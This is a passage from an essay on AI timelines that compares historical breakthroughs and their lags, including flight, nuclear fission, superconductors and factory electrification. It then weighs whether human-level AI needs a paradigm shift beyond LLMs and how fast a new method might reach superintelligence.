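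A developer who spent heavily to build an AI equivalent of the *Great Eastern*, with five times the training compute of any earlier model, would bring progress forward by only about seven months. Even 10,000 times as much compute would bring it forward by only 3.4 years, and no company could plausibly outspend its rivals by that factor.

At the historical rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a large robust jump in the next ten years is about 1%. But AI sets records far more often than most older technologies did. If each new record had the historical 1.4% chance of being such a jump, a decade with 20 records would have a 25% chance of at least one. Neither number is a forecast, since a century's worth of progress at AI's present pace is hard to imagine. Jumps of one to five years would matter most to a current timeline, but they fall below AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. Grace lists the distribution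 of smaller jumps among the questions she left open.

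## How long past breakthroughs were in coming, and how long they took to matter

The atomic bomb and high-temperature superconductors both jumped more than a century ahead of their trends. The bomb changed the course of a war within days, but the superconductors still have few everyday uses after about forty years. A forecaster using this history in a timeline needs to know how long people waited for each breakthrough and how long it then took to matter.

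A technology goes from an idea to a first working case, then to useful performance, and then to wide effect. The time the first step takes is evidence about the arrival rate, the chance per year that someone finds a new method. The other two steps make up the lag, the time between finding a method and its large effect.

| Technology | Idea to first working case | First case to useful performance | Usefulness to wide effect |
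|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799–1903: 104 years | 1903–1919: 16 years | 1919–late 1950s: about 40 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1933–1942: 9 years | 1942–1945: under 3 years | Immediate |
| High-temperature superconductors | 1911–1986: 75 years | 1986–2000s: about 20 years | Not yet |
| Factory electrification | 1821–1883: 62 years | 1883–1885: 2 years | 1885–1920s: about 40 years |

The starting dates are the least reliable part of the table. The flight row begins with George Cayley, an English engineer who sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. If it began with the Wright brothers' first experiments in 1899, the wait would be four years instead of 104. The electricity row begins with Michael Faraday's demonstration that a current could make a wire circle a magnet, which was far from a plan for powering a factory. What counts as "useful" is also a matter of choice, since an army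 scout could have used an aeroplane long before one crossed the Atlantic.

### Powered flight

The Wrights' longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, their third machine could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. The brothers then stopped flying until 1908 because they were troubled by spies and frustrated with officials. That September Wilbur flew for more than 91 minutes in France, about three times as long as the French record set two weeks earlier (Historic Wings, 2016). The inventors therefore spent more than two of the first five years of powered flight on the ground, for reasons that had little to do with engineering.

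The first flight was not possible until inventors had a light petrol engine, a way to control the machine in the air, and good data on wings. In 1901 the Wrights' glider produced much less lift than the published tables implied, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Crossing the Atlantic then required longer range. Governments paid for large bombers during the First World War, and a newspaper prize gave crews a reason to modify one for the crossing. Even the winning flight took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing. Airliners did not carry more people across the Atlantic than ships did until the late 1950s.

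### Nuclear energy

The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction while walking in London in 1933. He needed an element whose atoms would split when hit by a neutron and release two neutrons for each one absorbed. Those two would split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on, as long as the lump was big enough to keep too many neutrons from escaping. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time. Szilard later remembered only that the speech came in August, September or October.

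Leo Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He suspected beryllium because its published mass suggested that it could break apart, but he was relying on an incorrect mass for helium. The evidence he needed came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Physicists in Chicago achieved a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the bomb followed in the summer of 1945.

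Fission was discovered five years after Szilard's idea, the first chain reaction followed four years later, and the weapon came less than three years after that. Civilian nuclear power used the same physics but developed more slowly, reaching public grids only in the mid-1950s and becoming a major source of electricity in the 1970s and 1980s.

### High-temperature superconductors

In 1986, 75 years into the search, two IBM researchers found the first promising ceramic superconductor. Only a year later, another ceramic worked above 77 kelvin, nitrogen's boiling point, so engineers could cool a superconductor with cheap liquid nitrogen instead of expensive liquid helium. Grace reports that the temperature record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988.

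The discovery came quickly once researchers looked in the right place, but practical use took much longer because the new materials were brittle and current passed poorly from one crystal grain to the next. Manufacturers had to learn to deposit the materials as thin, carefully aligned films on metal tape. Short power cables entered service in the 2000s, but most hospital scanners still use older metal superconductors and liquid helium. AI Impacts measured the temperature record, which did not reflect these manufacturing problems.

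### Factory electrification

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that was useful long before it had a wide effect. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Reliable motors of more than one horsepower arrived in 1885. Yet by 1889 electric motors supplied only about 0.25% of the power that drove American factory machinery. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) puts the share at under 5% in 1899, when only 3% of homes had electric light.

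In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The whole system turned all day, however few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. The first factory owners to use electric motors kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. In 1895, a visitor to a Connecticut textile mill found a single motor driving 1,200 looms this way.

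The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required instead of in rows beneath a shaft, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and shut down one department without stopping the others. But owners were slow to make the change. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, mostly blame the cost of replacing plants that still ran well. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–1917.

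Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over those ten years, American manufacturers' output from a given amount of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1%. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but electricity was not the only one. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, hourly industrial wages had risen by 50–70% relative to prices in a decade, and employers had become pickier about whom they hired. Productivity did not rise in every country that electrified. Old factories explain much of the delay, but some of it may have been because electricity was not yet much better than steam for many early users.

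### Neural networks

The main methods behind today's AI waited for different things.

| Method | Published | Large effect | Wait | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 2012, AlexNet | 26 years | Labelled data, graphics chips, smaller ideas |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2015–2016, Google's speech recognition and translation | About 19 years | Data and chips |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2013–2014, most image-recognition research | 1–2 years | Very little |
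| Transformer | 2017 | 2020–2022, GPT-3 and ChatGPT | 3–5 years | Money for much larger training runs |

Backpropagation, the main algorithm for training neural networks, works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Mathematicians had worked out the core of the method by the 1970s, but a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. It soon had a narrow use in reading handwritten digits. By 1989 a Bell Labs network trained on about 7,300 of them could read postcodes, and banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s.

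AlexNet trained on 1.2 million photographs taken from the internet and labelled by thousands of online workers. Training took under a week on two gaming graphics cards. AlexNet also used techniques developed after 1986 that made deep networks easier to train. Still, most of the 26-year wait was for resources that other industries were developing for their own purposes.

The first obstacle to the Transformer was conceptual. Researchers took three years to go from adding attention to translation networks to relying on it alone. After that, the main obstacle was money. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly ten thousand times as much compute as Google had used for its larger 2017 translation model. By the time of ChatGPT, hardly any technical obstacles remained. OpenAI released a model trained on human feedback in January 2022, then put a similar one on a free website ten months later and drew an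 estimated 100 million users in two months.

The waits in the table become shorter, partly because later methods could use chips and data that had accumulated for earlier ones. But the table is also limited to methods that have already mattered. A method from 2020 that will transform AI in 2040 can't appear yet, so every recent entry must have had a short wait. The trend therefore doesn't show that the next method will matter almost at once.

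### What a crash programme can buy

The Manhattan Project shortened the time between a known reaction and a usable weapon. Its leaders paid for several ways of separating uranium isotopes at once, and for reactors to make plutonium as an alternative. They also had two bomb designs, so when the simpler one turned out in 1944 not to work with plutonium, they shifted their effort to the other instead of starting again. Pursuing several approaches at once wastes a lot of money, but a single failure causes much less delay.

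The Manhattan Project began only after physicists had established the essential facts. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in 1932, and Hahn and Strassmann had found fission. Other researchers had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases spare neutrons, estimated that a bomb might need only kilograms of material, and discovered plutonium. A government that launched the same project in 1933 would have been paying for engineering before anyone had discovered the reaction the bomb relied on.

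More money might have uncovered the missing fact a little sooner, though. In the mid-1930s Szilard wanted about £2,000 to test all the known elements one by one, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise it. The experiment alone did not guarantee the discovery, since Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934 and mistook the products for new heavy elements. But Szilard would have been looking for extra neutrons, which might have been harder to misinterpret. Spending billions of dollars on factories at that stage would not have saved any time, but a small search might have saved years.

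The first working transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, failed within weeks, and the next working one came eight years later. Grace attributes the delay mostly to a lack of financial support. She suspects that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, brought fast communication across the ocean years earlier.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project is a case of heavy spending without a breakthrough. Starting in 1982, the government spent roughly $400 million over ten years on computers designed to draw logical inferences on many processors at once. The project produced working parallel machines and trained a generation of researchers. But the machines never gained the broad reasoning ability that the project had promised, and ordinary commercial computers caught up with them in speed. Japan had funded the engineering before anyone knew whether the method could produce that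 ability. Meanwhile, small academic groups were reviving neural networks on much lower budgets.

The contrast between these two projects is a reason to ask what a large AI programme would be paying for. Money is more likely to shorten a wait for chips, data or factories than a wait for an idea that nobody has had. But two projects are too few to establish a rule, and historians can always find, in hindsight, something that a failed programme lacked.

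### What experts expected

Rutherford's 1933 speech, which Szilard read about, is the most famous case of an expert dismissing a breakthrough shortly before it happened. Contemporary accounts disagree about his exact words. In the Times' version, reproduced by Today in Science History, he says that anyone expecting power from the transformation of "these atoms" was talking moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, only paraphrases him, dismissing such expectations as "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, carried a cable claiming that experiments had settled the matter.

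Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on the version of his statement. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people reacted to the discovery, quote a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". That version was correct, because nobody knew of fission, and when his colleagues fired protons at lithium, so few hit a nucleus that the apparatus used far more energy than it released. But according to a 1939 biography, he also said that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent, which was a bad forecast.

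Rutherford knew that atoms held a great deal of energy but doubted that anyone could release it at will. His 1904 textbook described an enormous store of it in radioactive atoms, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. The *Nature* report of his speech even predicts that the neutron, the particle Szilard's idea required, will be a powerful research tool.

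Other experts had been hopeful for decades. As Badash and colleagues recount, an American chemist wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, warned in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator. Francis Aston told the British Association in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive a liner across the Atlantic and back. They were closer than Rutherford to the truth about what was possible, but a forecaster who took them to mean "soon" would have been wrong for a generation. Soddy also saw that the missing step was a way for the break-up of one radioactive atom to trigger another, as one reaction sets off the next in a chemical explosive.

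Once physicists had a mechanism, many still got the timing wrong. Badash and colleagues report that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought any weapon would have to be built by the next generation. The first one took six and a half years. The physicists may have been judging by the usual pace of physics, without allowing for a wartime government that would spend whatever was needed.

The evidence for Wilbur Wright's well-known failed forecast is thinner. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright told this story while accepting a medal, seven years after the remark. He had made the remark when his glider had just disappointed him. A letter from January 1908 is better evidence of his foresight, because he wrote it before the outcome. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1908) predicted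 that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. He was right, though hardly anyone quotes the prediction. The major powers had spent vastly more by the end of the First World War. Wright had reasons to be optimistic, because he hoped to sell aeroplanes to those governments.

### Common patterns, and the cases people forget

Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, proposes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a technology is nearly always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa suggests that inventors racing to make something work at all ignore everything that would make it practical. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser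 partly because his rivals were trying more useful designs that were harder to get right.

The atomic bomb is his clearest exception. He attributes this to wartime secrecy and scarce materials, which pushed the project to solve the practical problems before its first test. Physics probably mattered at least as much. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and any bomb that works at all releases enormous energy, so a weak first version was hardly possible.

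Like Grace, Korzekwa finds that progress often speeds up after a major advance. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser and about every six months for more than fifteen years after it. The capacity of long-distance telecommunications doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. But the pattern does not always hold, since progress in computer hardware stayed smooth through several changes of technology.

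He argues that rapid progress also tends to come before a major advance, often from inventions that few people remember. For example, explosive flashes in the 1940s were already much brighter than earlier lamps. He concedes a dull explanation: almost everything was accelerating between 1700 and 1950, so any invention from that period would follow unusually fast progress.

In Korzekwa's last pattern, experts disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it. Manhattan Project scientists' estimates of the first bomb's power varied widely, and some expected it to fail. Few laser researchers believed in the design that succeeded. Scepticism and confusion about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. The experts were mostly aware of what they didn't know, though. Penicillin researchers, for example, argued about whether it was stable and how well it would treat infections,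 but they agreed that the mould made something that stopped bacteria.

Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his examples began as candidates for AI Impacts' search for discontinuities, so technologies with a clear first version and a convenient measure are overrepresented. The pattern of terrible first versions may not apply to a technology that improves by many small steps, because it may have no clear first version.

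Stories about mistaken experts come from an even more biased sample. People repeat Rutherford's remark because fission followed it. If experts dismissed a hundred technologies and five of them arrived within a decade, writers would retell those five stories, and expert scepticism would look worthless even though it was right 95% of the time. People also remember some failed optimistic predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

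How much we can learn from experts dismissing a breakthrough depends on how often they also dismiss breakthroughs that really are far away. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and leading experts dismiss 80% of breakthroughs that arrive within ten years and 95% of those that don't. If they dismiss this one, its chance falls only to about 8.6%. If they endorse it, its chance rises to about 31%. The 10%, 80% and 95% figures are invented, and we can't estimate the real ones from famous misses, because nobody has counted the dismissals that turned out to be right.

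## Whether human-level AI needs another paradigm shift

Many AI researchers doubt that current methods can produce AGI. If they are right, AGI requires a discovery nobody has made yet, which lengthens the timeline. Otherwise, LLMs will eventually lead to AGI, and a new paradigm can only make it arrive sooner.

Either way, AGI arrives on the earlier of two dates:

arrival = the earlier of (date LLMs reach AGI, date another method reaches AGI)

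If LLMs can't reach AGI, its arrival depends only on when another method succeeds. Suppose a forecaster expects LLMs to reach AGI in 2032 and another method to do so in 2040. Concluding that LLMs can't would push the forecast back eight years. If the forecaster had expected the other method to succeed in 2029, the forecast would stay at 2029.

### The AAAI survey

People who say that experts expect LLMs to fall short usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to come from "scaling up current AI approaches".

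That wording covers every method in use, including LLMs, but it is only about scaling them. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon, through three more changes as big as reasoning models, each built on top of an LLM.

The survey in AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, including robots, so the 76% may well describe far fewer than 475 people. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were brand new. The survey shows that many academics thought something was missing, but it provides little evidence about what that was or whether developers could add it to an LLM.

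### Continual learning and sample efficiency

Critics of LLMs most often name two missing abilities. One is sample efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level at a given task. A learner that needs 10 examples is 100 times as sample-efficient as one that needs 1,000. The ratio depends on what counts as an example and on whether the comparison accounts for what each learner already knew.

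A system has continual learning if it keeps improving from experience after its release, retains those improvements, and can build on them without losing old skills. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can learn from its context window, the text available to it during a session, but by default it doesn't carry what it learned into the next session. Developers can train it further, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

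A system could have one ability without the other. For example, an assistant that updated its parameters every night but needed five hundred corrections to change a habit would learn continually, but too slowly for anyone to want to employ it.

### The gap between people and LLMs

The argument for a new paradigm starts from things that people do and LLMs don't. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives a more ordinary example. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools to help produce his podcast, and found it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of them. He blamed this largely on the lack of continual learning.

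By June 2026 Patel was emphasising sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

Patel doubts that this gap has narrowed much. He thinks AI companies have mostly widened the training data by paying hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. As evidence, he points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and argues that distillation lets rivals copy data but not training tricks. But a model's answers also reflect the tricks used to train it, which weakens his argument.

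### Whether scale would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each word, so LLMs might simply be too small. Patel puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. To see how much size could help, he uses the same kind of scaling formula as Ho and colleagues, in which A ÷ N^α is the error from limited model size and B ÷ D^β the error from limited training text. If a developer has divided compute between them in the best way, then α × (A ÷ N^α) equals β × (B ÷ D^β). An infinitely large model would make the first term vanish. The developer could then use less text until the second term had grown by the same amount, leaving the total error unchanged. That would cut the text needed by a factor of

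(1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β)

With the constants from the Chinchilla paper (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even a 50,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 6,000-fold.

The calculation is sound, but the formula describes average error in predicting text. People are much worse than LLMs at that task, and the formula does not show how quickly a trained model learns a new job.

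The comparison with people may also be unfair. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people learn quickly mainly because they already know so much. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game to disguise objects such as ladders and monsters. When the main visual cues were hidden together, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. Several of these changes had little effect on an AI agent playing a similar game, because it had never used those cues. Likewise, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move.

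Evolution might have supplied some of that knowledge, but the genome can't hold much of it. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, though at two bits per letter it is under one. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The senses supply far more data than the genome. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's sensory input, counted in tokens, plausibly matches the training data of a leading model. Gwern, in *LLM Catapult*, finds such comparisons unconvincing because most sensory input is extremely repetitive. Patel and Byrnes add that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else.

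In a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison, in which a learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the books and videos it can use, and then 30 hours of driving practice. He said no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, because companies would have used it instead of collecting so much driving data. The essay's author put the chance at about 60% that a hugely scaled-up version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computers. But the author agreed that some algorithmic ideas were still missing. The two mainly disagree about how different those ideas will be from what developers already use.

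### Candidates for the missing method

Byrnes expects human-level AI to use a learning algorithm like the brain's. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about a hundred million similar repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which nobody understands. People invented farming, science and rockets with that one design. If he is right about the cortex, researchers still have something important to discover. It doesn't follow that LLMs will fail to reach human level, and *Foom & Doom 1* states that claim as a belief without defending it.

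Byrnes argues elsewhere that humanity developed mathematics and science over thousands of years without anyone supplying new training data, and he doubts that millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for as long could do the same. They could keep new ideas in their context windows, but that space is limited. If they trained on their own conclusions, he expects they would lock in mistakes and then build on them. However, LLMs could also run experiments, discard ideas that failed, and pass the rest on as training data for the next model, much as human generations do. It is unclear whether errors or knowledge would accumulate faster, and this may be the most important question in the debate.

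Yann LeCun thinks LLMs learn to predict the wrong thing. He wants AI to learn largely by watching video, building an internal "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions. The system would predict a simplified description of what happens next instead of every pixel, then use those predictions to plan. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to pursue this at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI supports part of his case, arguing that text leaves out everyday knowledge writers take for granted. But it also argues that passively watching video can't teach a system how to act.

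Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training examples. He favours neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those answering thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Leading LLMs now write and run ordinary programs while working on an answer, and Marcus counts this as neurosymbolic AI. If he is right, LLM developers have already made part of the shift he wanted without abandoning LLMs.

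Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful neurons so that it can keep learning. Most of the work is still ahead. Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion parameters, while the experiments that Sutton and colleagues published in 2024 used small networks and mostly addressed a different problem, that networks trained for a long time become worse at learning anything new.

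### Barriers that LLMs have passed

LLMs have passed many of the barriers that critics named in the past. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, LLMs were correctly answering questions about such situations.

He later argued that small errors would ruin long answers. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, and no mistake can be undone, the chance that all n steps are right is

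(1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step and can't correct its mistakes, it will get a 500-step answer right less than 1% of the time. But reasoning models have learned to notice and repair their own mistakes, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

LLMs have also improved quickly on tests designed to be hard for them. The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4, from Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems.

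| Test | Best score near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 10%, March 2025 | 77%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | About 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's set-up | None | 99.9%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

Google reported the ARC-AGI-2 score of 77% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. The September scores are all for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the ARC Prize Foundation and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month. The FrontierMath comparison is slightly uneven, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

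ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant test here because players have to learn each game's rules as they play. Astra got both of its scores on the same day. In the provider's set-up, the software around the model used OpenAI's features for managing its context. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Still, the 37-point difference between the scores suggests that part of the weakness was in how the model kept track of what it had learned, which developers can improve without a new paradigm.

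### What the tests leave out

A program can grade all of these tests, so developers can train for them. Much real work can't be graded this way, and its results can take a long time to arrive. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, so training on such tasks would teach the model no more than one bit per million tokens. A start-up that takes five years to succeed or fail would provide far less information per token. This is a good reason not to infer from a perfect FrontierMath score that an LLM will soon be able to run a company.

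Sceptics can overuse the objection, though. Someone who calls every test checkable once LLMs have passed it isn't predicting anything. The ARC puzzles are harder to dismiss, because their designers said in advance that the puzzles tested the ability to learn something new. An AI took about five years to match typical human scores on the first version. On the third, the best score under the standard set-up passed 60% within six months.

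LLMs may also be able to do most jobs without learning as efficiently as people. Patel accepts that companies can afford to train models on common tasks, because they can spread the enormous cost over billions of sessions. Jobs full of unfamiliar problems are harder, and he counts software engineering among them. He would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

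### Adding the missing parts to LLMs

Many people take a middle position and expect developers to add the missing abilities to LLMs. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that longer context windows and better use of written notes will give LLMs a quite useful form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. An assistant might write down what it learned from a day's work and read the notes the next morning. Models vary in how well they use such notes. In the post's example, Anthropic's Claude ignored a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing it up.

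Some skills may require changes to a model's parameters, not just notes, much as a person who has read a hundred pages on swimming still has to learn to swim. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning was a major obstacle. But in August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that it was less of a barrier than people thought. Both men run companies that benefit if investors believe them.

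If developers let LLMs keep updating their parameters while deployed, the change would pass two of the three tests for a paradigm shift. Experience on the job would become a new input, and ability would rise along a new curve as a system spent longer in use. The change would fail the third test because, like the move to reasoning models, it would discard almost nothing. So part of the dispute is about words, and someone who says AGI needs a paradigm shift may agree with someone who says LLMs will get there with a few additions.

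Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, takes the middle view. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key paradigm, including LLMs trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks. He counts full automation of AI research as success. He called the estimate not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine going below 30% or above 90%. He gave about a 30% chance that developers would reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs.

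Greenblatt's 65% is conditional on AGI arriving before 2035. That condition raises the number, because AGI is more likely to come that early if LLMs are enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2035 if LLMs are enough and a 40% chance if they aren't. The 65% would then imply only about a 45% chance that LLMs are enough overall. Quoting the 65% without its condition therefore overstates his confidence in LLMs.

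### Evidence that would change the odds

One way to test whether human-level AI needs a new paradigm would be to put an LLM in an unfamiliar job for six months, with no new training data except what it gathered there, and compare its progress with a new employee's. If it improved as much as the employee, the case for a new paradigm would be much weaker. Another perfect benchmark score would do less to settle the debate, since both sides expect more of them. Byrnes suggests a simpler test in which he spends a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language without publishing any of it. He guesses that he would still use the language better than an LLM could.

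The number of expert examples a company needs to teach a model a new skill would also be informative. If LLMs are learning to learn, that number should fall steeply with each generation of models. If it stays in the thousands while companies keep spending more on data, Patel's account looks right. Outsiders can see the spending but not the number of examples per skill.

Evidence that LLMs won't lead to AGI would probably build up slowly. The clearest sign would be several years in which compute and training data kept growing while performance on long, messy work stayed flat. A reply to Greenblatt argued that if LLMs haven't come close to automating AI research by 2030 to 2032, a new paradigm is probably necessary. Growth in compute will have had to slow by then, so scaling could no longer make up for what LLMs lack. If another kind of system matched LLMs with a thousandth of the data before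 then, that would show that a better method exists, though LLMs might still reach AGI first.

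## How fast a new paradigm would overtake the old one

Before a better method than LLMs could bring AGI, someone would have to notice its promise, train it on a large scale and fix its early faults, while LLMs kept improving. Estimates of how long this would take range from about a week to a decade, depending on how much of today's equipment the new method could use and how much research would remain once it began to look impressive.

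The last part of this period is the takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

### The computing power already in place

AlexNet changed image recognition within two years partly because it could use an overhang, meaning resources already in place that a new method can use at once. A successor to LLMs might inherit a much larger overhang of data centres, large text datasets, and thousands of engineers who know how to manage large training runs.

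Alexander relies on this overhang in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. His argument has four premises:

1. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT.
2. Developers spent most of that time scaling up.
3. They now have enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.
4. Any leading lab willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it that power.

He concludes that a method invented in 2030 could have its full effect soon afterwards.

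Scaling explains only part of the five years. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by mid-2020, three years after the Transformer appeared. Much of the remaining time went to training with human feedback and turning the model into a product, and a new method might need similar work.

The claim about existing computing power is stronger. Byrnes, who disagrees with Alexander about much else, makes a similar point in *Foom & Doom 1*. Between the first LLMs in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, developers had to build huge data centres and train many experts, and they wouldn't have to do either again for a new paradigm. However, the hardware might not suit the next method. A method that, unlike the Transformer, had to learn strictly one step at a time could leave most of a data centre idle.

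It is also unclear when a lab would move its chips to a new paradigm. Alexander expects labs to avoid new paradigms for as long as scaling LLMs works, so the overhang would speed up a new paradigm only after a lab decided to try it. If LLMs kept improving until 2034, a method invented in 2030 might spend four years in small academic experiments and then reach full scale in less than a year.

### Byrnes's case for a very fast takeoff

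Byrnes thinks the next method will need hardly any of this equipment. His argument, from June 2025, also has four premises:

1. A fairly simple learning algorithm underlies human intelligence, and LLMs lack it.
2. Training an AI with that algorithm would take very little computing power.
3. By the time such an AI did anything impressive, researchers would have finished nearly all the work needed for superintelligence.
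4. No obstacle that takes long to remove lies between those two points.

He guesses that the remaining research would take 0 to 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* envisions millions for the same gap. He expects at most two years to pass between the new method seeming irrelevant to AGI and its reaching superintelligence. A single training run might even produce all of that progress, perhaps within a week. None of this requires the AI to improve itself.

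Byrnes uses "seemingly irrelevant" to mean something like probabilistic programming today. It does best on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most people in AI ignore it.

A common objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he points to exceptions that people could arguably have invented much earlier, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. Its proof need not be long or complicated.

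These examples show that a valuable idea can stay hidden, but not how often that happens. A failed search should lower our confidence that there is something to find. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a simple algorithm that needs little compute exists, and thinks past research had a 60% chance of finding it if it did. Since nobody has found it, their confidence should fall to about 29%. If past research had only a 20% chance, because most of the money went into LLMs, it should fall only to about 44%.

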